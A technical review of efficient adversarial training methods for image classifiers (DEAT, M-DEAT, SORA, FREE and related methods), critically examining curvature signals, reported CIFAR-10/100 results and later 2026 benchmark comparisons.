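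where l_xx is the local value at that point. If s doubles and q stays the same, the gradient doubles and the curvature quadruples, so the two rise together. But suppose that s stays the same and the attack drives q down from 0.5 to 0.01. The gradient nearly doubles, from 0.5s to 0.99s, while the curvature falls to about a twenty-fifth of its former value. The correlation should therefore be good as a network's scores become more sensitive to the pixels, and poor on images that the network confidently misclassifies. A strong attack produces many of those.

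### Measuring curvature from two gradients

Curvature is a change in the gradient, so two gradients show it more directly than one. *SORA* uses this for single-step training. The attack computes one gradient at its random starting point. The pass that updates the weights supplies a second, at the perturbed image, by the same economy that FREE relies on. The paper's measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between the two. If g is the first gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives and αv the step between the two points, then for small steps

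$$1-\text{PertAlign}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\big\lVert h_{\perp g}\big\rVert^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The subscript means that only the part of h perpendicular to g counts. If the loss is linear, H is zero and PertAlign is exactly 1, however steep the surface is. Dividing by the size of g also removes the dependence on steepness that makes l_X hard to interpret.

During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, and accuracy against FGSM and PGD visibly diverged about 50 batches later, around batch 3,825. With 128 images per batch, that gap is roughly an eighth of an epoch. Catastrophic overfitting often sets in within a single epoch, so checking a quantity once per epoch, as M-DEAT does with l_X, will usually be too late to prevent it.

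The training method, also called SORA, uses the two gradients to set the size of the attack step. Let p be the direction of the step (the signs of g) and g′ the second gradient. The ratio

$$v=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

compares the slope along the attack direction after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is quadratic and the slope has fallen to a fraction v after a step of size α, it reaches zero at a distance of α/(1 − v), which is where the loss peaks. SORA puts a fixed 0.02 in place of α, caps the result at 2ε, and keeps a running average of v so that one unusual batch has little effect. With ε at 8/255, the step stays at its cap of 16/255 until the slope falls by about 32% across a step. At v = 0.5 it is roughly 10/255, and at v = 0 about 5/255. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and that value. Like FREE, SORA works with a slight lag, because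 it applies the step size from one batch to the next.

In Tsiligkaridis (2022), each perturbation is a weighted average of the directions from successive steps, so it shrinks at pixels where the gradient changes sign between steps. Its length therefore gives information about how the loss curves that the size of a single gradient does not.

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at the cap for all but a few early batches, because the loss was close enough to linear that the curvature signal rarely reduced the step. This also matters for DEAT, because the 2021 measurements of l_X come from CIFAR-10, where a fixed large step already works much of the time. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, SORA adjusted the step throughout training. It reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding standard combination of attacks, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM, a single-step method with stronger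 random noise. Its lead was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, at 18.56% compared with 15.52%.

Removing the curvature-based step size from SORA on PathMNIST cut accuracy against PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random variation between pixels left it at 45.35%. So the curvature signal accounts for most of the gain on that dataset. The paper's baselines include FREE but not DEAT, so it doesn't show how well l_X would do on images where the loss is curved.

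## What the experiments measured

Wang's group judged the gradient rule by how robust the trained networks were and how many minutes training took. M-DEAT usually came close to the robustness of FREE and PGD in less time. U-FGSM was faster than M-DEAT in every comparison, and M-DEAT was clearly more robust than U-FGSM only in the long runs.

### The 2021 set-up

Wang and colleagues trained PreAct-ResNet 18 and the larger Wide-ResNet 34 on CIFAR-10, and only Wide-ResNet 34 on CIFAR-100. Every run used a single GeForce RTX 2080Ti graphics card, so the training times are comparable.

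The experiments tested the networks with FGSM, PGD-100 and CW-20 (the C&W attack with 20 steps), all within the usual limit of 8/255. PGD-100 and CW-20 both use steps of 2/255. C&W maximizes the margin of the wrong class instead of the usual loss. This makes it a useful check, because a network can look more robust than it is when the gradient of the usual loss leads the attacker in poor directions.

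The short schedule lasts 10 to 12 epochs and uses two techniques from Wong and colleagues: a learning rate that rises and then falls during the run, and half-precision arithmetic, which speeds up each pass. The results are averages over three random seeds. The long schedule lasts 50 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epochs 25 and 40. The group used it only for PreAct-ResNet 18 on CIFAR-10.

### Short runs

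These are the results for PreAct-ResNet 18 on CIFAR-10. The accuracy columns cover unaltered images and two of the attacks.

| Method | Unaltered | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-FGSM | 78.45% | 43.86% | 43.04% | 5.6 |
| DEAT-3 | 80.09% | 42.94% | 42.26% | 5.8 |
| M-DEAT | 79.88% | 43.38% | 43.36% | 6.0 |
| FREE-4 | 78.46% | 43.97% | 43.16% | 7.8 |
| PGD-7 | 70.90% | 43.17% | 41.01% | 15.1 |
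| FREE-8 | 74.56% | 44.11% | 42.49% | 15.7 |

M-DEAT took 23% less time than FREE-4 and 60% less than PGD-7, with similar robustness. The comparison with PGD-7 is uneven, though, because PGD-7 updates the weights only once per batch. In ten epochs it makes 10M updates, where M is the number of batches, while FREE-4 makes 40M. PGD-7's low accuracy on unaltered images suggests that it had too little training, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit this schedule.

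FREE-4's 40M backpropagations took 7.8 minutes, so M-DEAT's 6.0 minutes correspond to about 31M, or just under three replays per epoch on average. The same calculation gives nearly 30M for U-FGSM. Ten epochs would need only 20M, so the group probably trained it for about 15 here. U-FGSM did slightly better than M-DEAT against PGD-100 and slightly worse against CW-20. It is M-DEAT's closest competitor, but the paper compares the two in a separate table, not the main one.

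Comparing M-DEAT with DEAT-3 is the best available test of the gradient signal itself, because DEAT-3 runs the same loop but adds replays on a fixed schedule. M-DEAT was 0.44 points more robust against PGD-100 and 1.10 points more robust against CW-20, and took 3% more time. With Wide-ResNet 34, it led by 0.88 and 0.66 points and took 4% more time. The gradient rule therefore did a little better than the fixed schedule on CIFAR-10, but some of the gain may come from the additional computation. The experiments didn't include a fixed schedule with exactly the same number of backpropagations as M-DEAT, which would have shown whether it did.

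The larger network raised most of the scores but left the overall pattern the same. M-DEAT scored 45.27% against PGD-100 after 43.1 minutes of training, FREE-4 scored 46.17% after 55.4 minutes, and FREE-8 scored 46.99% after 110.8 minutes. Wang and colleagues say M-DEAT achieves 97% of FREE-8's training effect in 40% of the time. The ratio is about right, but it understates the loss of 1.7 points against PGD-100, because all the methods in this test lie within 2.6 points of each other.

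On CIFAR-100, M-DEAT lost most of its time advantage over FREE-4. It took 52.9 minutes, 5% less than FREE-4's 55.8, and their accuracy was nearly identical. M-DEAT scored 24.33% against PGD-100 and 23.08% against CW-20, and FREE-4 scored 24.31% and 23.24%. M-DEAT's time corresponds to about 38M backpropagations, so the gradient crossed its threshold more often than on CIFAR-10. DEAT-3 took 41.7 minutes and was less than half a percentage point behind on both attacks. U-FGSM took 41.6 minutes and scored 24.17% against PGD-100 and 22.93% against CW-20.

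The gradient rule worked on a new dataset without the manual change that DEAT-40% needed, as it was designed to, but its extra replays added very little robustness.

### Fifty epochs

The long schedule gives PGD-7 enough training to show what it can do.

| Method | Unaltered | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-FGSM | 81.99% | 45.77% | 45.74% | 40.3 |
| FREE-4 | 85.00% | 45.64% | 46.55% | 81.7 |
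| FAT | 84.15% | 45.49% | 46.09% | 91.8 |
| M-DEAT | 84.57% | 47.81% | 47.58% | 100.5 |
| FREE-6 | 82.49% | 48.16% | 47.42% | 122.4 |
| PGD-7 | 80.07% | 49.03% | 47.95% | 158.8 |
| FREE-8 | 81.22% | 48.14% | 47.12% | 163.2 |

M-DEAT took 37% less time than PGD-7. Its accuracy was 1.22 points lower against PGD-100 and 0.37 points lower against CW-20, but 4.5 points higher on unaltered images, which would be a good tradeoff for many uses. U-FGSM took 40% of M-DEAT's time but was about two points less accurate against both attacks, so M-DEAT's extra computation made a visible difference here, unlike in the short runs.

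M-DEAT also finished 18% sooner than FREE-6. Wang and colleagues write that M-DEAT had higher accuracy "on all evaluation tasks", but in their own results FREE-6 was 0.35 points more accurate against PGD-100.

FREE with five replays (FREE-5) would have been a fairer comparison, because M-DEAT's time corresponds to an average of 4.9 replays per epoch. The group did not test FREE-5, which would have taken about 102 minutes. Averaging the FREE-4 and FREE-6 results gives 46.9% accuracy against PGD-100 and 47.0% against CW-20, so M-DEAT might have beaten FREE-5 by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The margin may be even smaller. FREE gained nothing from going beyond six replays, which suggests diminishing returns, so the fifth replay may have brought more than half of the gain between four and six. With equal computation, the dynamic schedule probably improves on FREE by less than a point.

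### What M+ acceleration saved

The M+ versions of PGD, TRADES and MART also ran for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. In the table, F+ marks versions that use FAT's early stopping of individual attacks instead of the gradient rule.

| Method | Unaltered | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Minutes | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 80.07% | 49.03% | 47.95% | 158.8 | |
| M+PGD | 80.82% | 49.12% | 48.13% | 144.1 | −9% |
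| TRADES | 79.39% | 51.48% | 48.89% | 456.2 | |
| F+TRADES | 81.61% | 50.55% | 48.43% | 233.9 | −49% |
| M+TRADES | 80.26% | 51.19% | 48.57% | 336.1 | −26% |
| MART | 75.59% | 54.23% | 48.60% | 147.7 | |
| F+MART | 83.62% | 48.88% | 46.42% | 234.4 | +59% |
| M+MART | 83.64% | 48.98% | 45.88% | 52.1 | −65% |

M+PGD gave the clearest result, matching PGD-7 on every measure, which supports the idea that early epochs do not need a seven-step attack. However, it saved little more than the 6.5% that the rule guarantees in a run of this length, so the number of steps must have risen to its cap almost as fast as the rule permits. A fixed schedule that added one step per epoch would have saved nearly as much, so this run provides little evidence about whether monitoring the gradient helps.

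With TRADES, the rule saved two hours and lowered robustness by about 0.3 points on each attack. FAT's method saved almost twice as much time but lowered robustness by 0.93 points against PGD-100 and 0.46 against CW-20.

The saving with MART is much larger, but M+MART's accuracy fell by 5.25 points against PGD-100 and 2.72 against CW-20, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose by 8 points. If both runs worked at the same speed, M+MART averaged about three attack steps per batch, compared with ten in MART. Apparently the gradient rarely crossed its threshold, so the attack stayed weak, and the rule could not detect the lost robustness.

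The MART timings are also odd. MART needs 11 backpropagations per batch, compared with eight for PGD-7. At PGD-7's speed per backpropagation, it should have taken at least 218 minutes, but the reported time is 147.7 minutes, less than PGD-7's. F+MART, which should shorten the attacks, took longer than MART. Wang and colleagues mention this slowdown but don't explain it. The runs may have differed in some detail of the code, in which case the 65% is unreliable too.

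The 2021 paper claims that the gradient rule can cut the time of existing methods by "up to 60%". Only M+MART comes close to that figure. Where robustness stayed roughly the same, the savings were 9% and 26%.

### Stopping before catastrophic overfitting

Wang and colleagues tested whether the gradient could serve as a warning of catastrophic overfitting. They trained models with U-FGSM for up to 30 epochs at four step sizes large enough to cause it, and compared their stopping rule with the saved-batch test from Wong and colleagues. Each entry below is an average over five seeds, with the spread after the ± sign.

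| Step size | PGD-100, gradient rule | PGD-100, saved batch | Average last epoch (gradient / batch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | 41.80 ± 0.7% | 40.47 ± 2.4% | 19.4 / 23 |
| 14/255 | 41.07 ± 0.8% | 40.77 ± 1.1% | 17.8 / 17.4 |
| 16/255 | 40.64 ± 0.6% | 40.98 ± 0.5% | 15.4 / 15.6 |
| 18/255 | 40.90 ± 0.9% | 39.35 ± 4.2% | 15.8 / 16.6 |

The 1.33-point lead at 12/255, the setting in the main text, is too small to count as a real difference with five seeds and a spread of 2.4 points. The gradient rule's consistency is more persuasive. Its spread never exceeded 0.9 points, while the saved batch produced spreads of 2.4 and 4.2, presumably because some runs went on too long. But the gradient rule also gave lower accuracy on unaltered images at every step size, by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

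At 12/255, the gradient rule also cut the average training time from 20.2 to 16.2 minutes, mostly by stopping earlier. Per epoch, it was between 5% and 11% faster across the four step sizes. Neither rule made these good training runs, since U-FGSM on the ordinary short schedule reached 43.86% in 5.6 minutes. The rule is useful as a precaution when someone does not know in advance which step size is safe.

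### How much weight the figures can bear

The main tables don't show how much results varied between runs, and many of the differences between methods are small. The steadier early-stopping results varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points from seed to seed. If the short runs varied as much, an average of three would still be uncertain by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is enough to reverse the order of M-DEAT, FREE-4 and U-FGSM. The group does not report how many seeds it used for the long runs. The differences in training time are much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

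In the long runs, the group tested each network against PGD-20 during training and kept the most robust version. The main text calls the images used for this test a validation set, but an appendix describes a PGD-20 test after every epoch on the first 1,280 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. If these were the same images, the selection used about an eighth of the final test data. That would slightly inflate the measured robustness of all the methods, though there is no obvious reason it would favour M-DEAT.

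A more important omission is AutoAttack, available since 2020. It runs several attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. It also sets step sizes automatically, so a researcher's poor choice of step size cannot make a network look robust. CW-20 provides some of the same protection, and M-DEAT's accuracy barely falls between PGD-100 and CW-20. But both attacks follow gradients with a fixed step, and the 2021 paper includes no test that would expose a weakness they share.

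### The later version and the next steps

In the summary accompanying their code, Wang and colleagues report that the later version improves training efficiency by up to 40% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is well below the 60% reported in 2021 and easier to believe. The summary doesn't include the methods behind these maximums or the corresponding accuracy, so it shows that the group applied the rule to a large dataset but not how the saving affected accuracy there.

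The experiments all use one kind of perturbation, in which the change to each pixel is limited. In the notes to their code repository, TrustAI's *DEAT*, Fu Wang and Ruan name other kinds as their next step. One common alternative limits the perturbation's overall Euclidean length, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The sum of absolute gradient values would then no longer be the natural signal, because the most an attacker can gain when the loss is close to linear depends on the gradient's Euclidean length. The long-term aim is one efficient procedure that works under several kinds of limit and on tasks beyond image classification.

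They also suggest combining the gradient rule with two other methods for saving computation, YOPO and Amata. YOPO uses only the network's first layer to generate the perturbation, which reduces the computation in each attack step. The gradient rule reduces the number of steps, so the two savings could in principle multiply. Amata adjusts the step size together with the number of steps, which M+PGD already does in a simple form.

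### DEAT and the methods of 2026

No independent test of DEAT seems to have appeared. In *FastAT Benchmark* (April 2026), Pan and Yao reimplemented over twenty adversarial training methods in one codebase and trained them all with the same network, schedule and data. They included FREE but not DEAT.

Their CIFAR-10 runs used ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and three seeds, and they chose the final version of each network with 1,000 images held back from the training set. These are some of the results:

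| Method | Unaltered | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREE | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

LIET and NuAT both use single-step attacks. LIET prevents catastrophic overfitting by removing label information during training, and NuAT penalizes the network for producing inconsistent outputs for slightly different versions of an image. Both came within about half a point of the best PGD result under AutoAttack, in roughly 40% of the time. LIET is Pan and Yao's earlier work, but a single-step method from another group supports the same finding. That method, FGSM-PGI, starts each attack from earlier gradients and reached 49.89% in 2,647 seconds.

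Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training, raised PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack by more than six points and added almost no training time. Pan and Yao report using it for all their methods, yet they list PGD both with and without it. The proper comparison for FREE is therefore PGD with averaging, which scored 6.15 points higher. FREE used far less computation, taking about as long to train as plain FGSM.

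The table also shows that AutoAttack, which is missing from the 2021 results, can change how methods compare. Under PGD-50, FREE appears 2.5 points more robust than PGD without averaging, but under AutoAttack the two are level. Another single-step method, SSAT, fell from 51.46% to 38.33%. Gaps of one or two points in the 2021 tables could easily shrink or reverse under AutoAttack.

Good results on CIFAR-10 do not always carry over to harder data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 14.41% and varied widely between seeds, while LIET reached 26.64% and PGD with averaging 26.90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, LIET reached 19.88% in 40% of the time that PGD with averaging took to reach 19.77%. FREE reached 13.51%.

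These figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2021 because the networks, length of training and attacks differ. Pan and Yao also used label smoothing, which trains the network towards less confident answers. The benchmark allows at most a rough guess. In the 50-epoch runs, M-DEAT was about two points more robust than FREE-4 against PGD-100 and one point more against CW-20. Adding two points to FREE's result on CIFAR-10 would give about 46% under AutoAttack, about four points below LIET and NuAT. M+ acceleration might do better, since it can be applied to PGD with weight averaging, but if it saved only 9% there, as it did in 2021, the run would still take more than twice as long as LIET.
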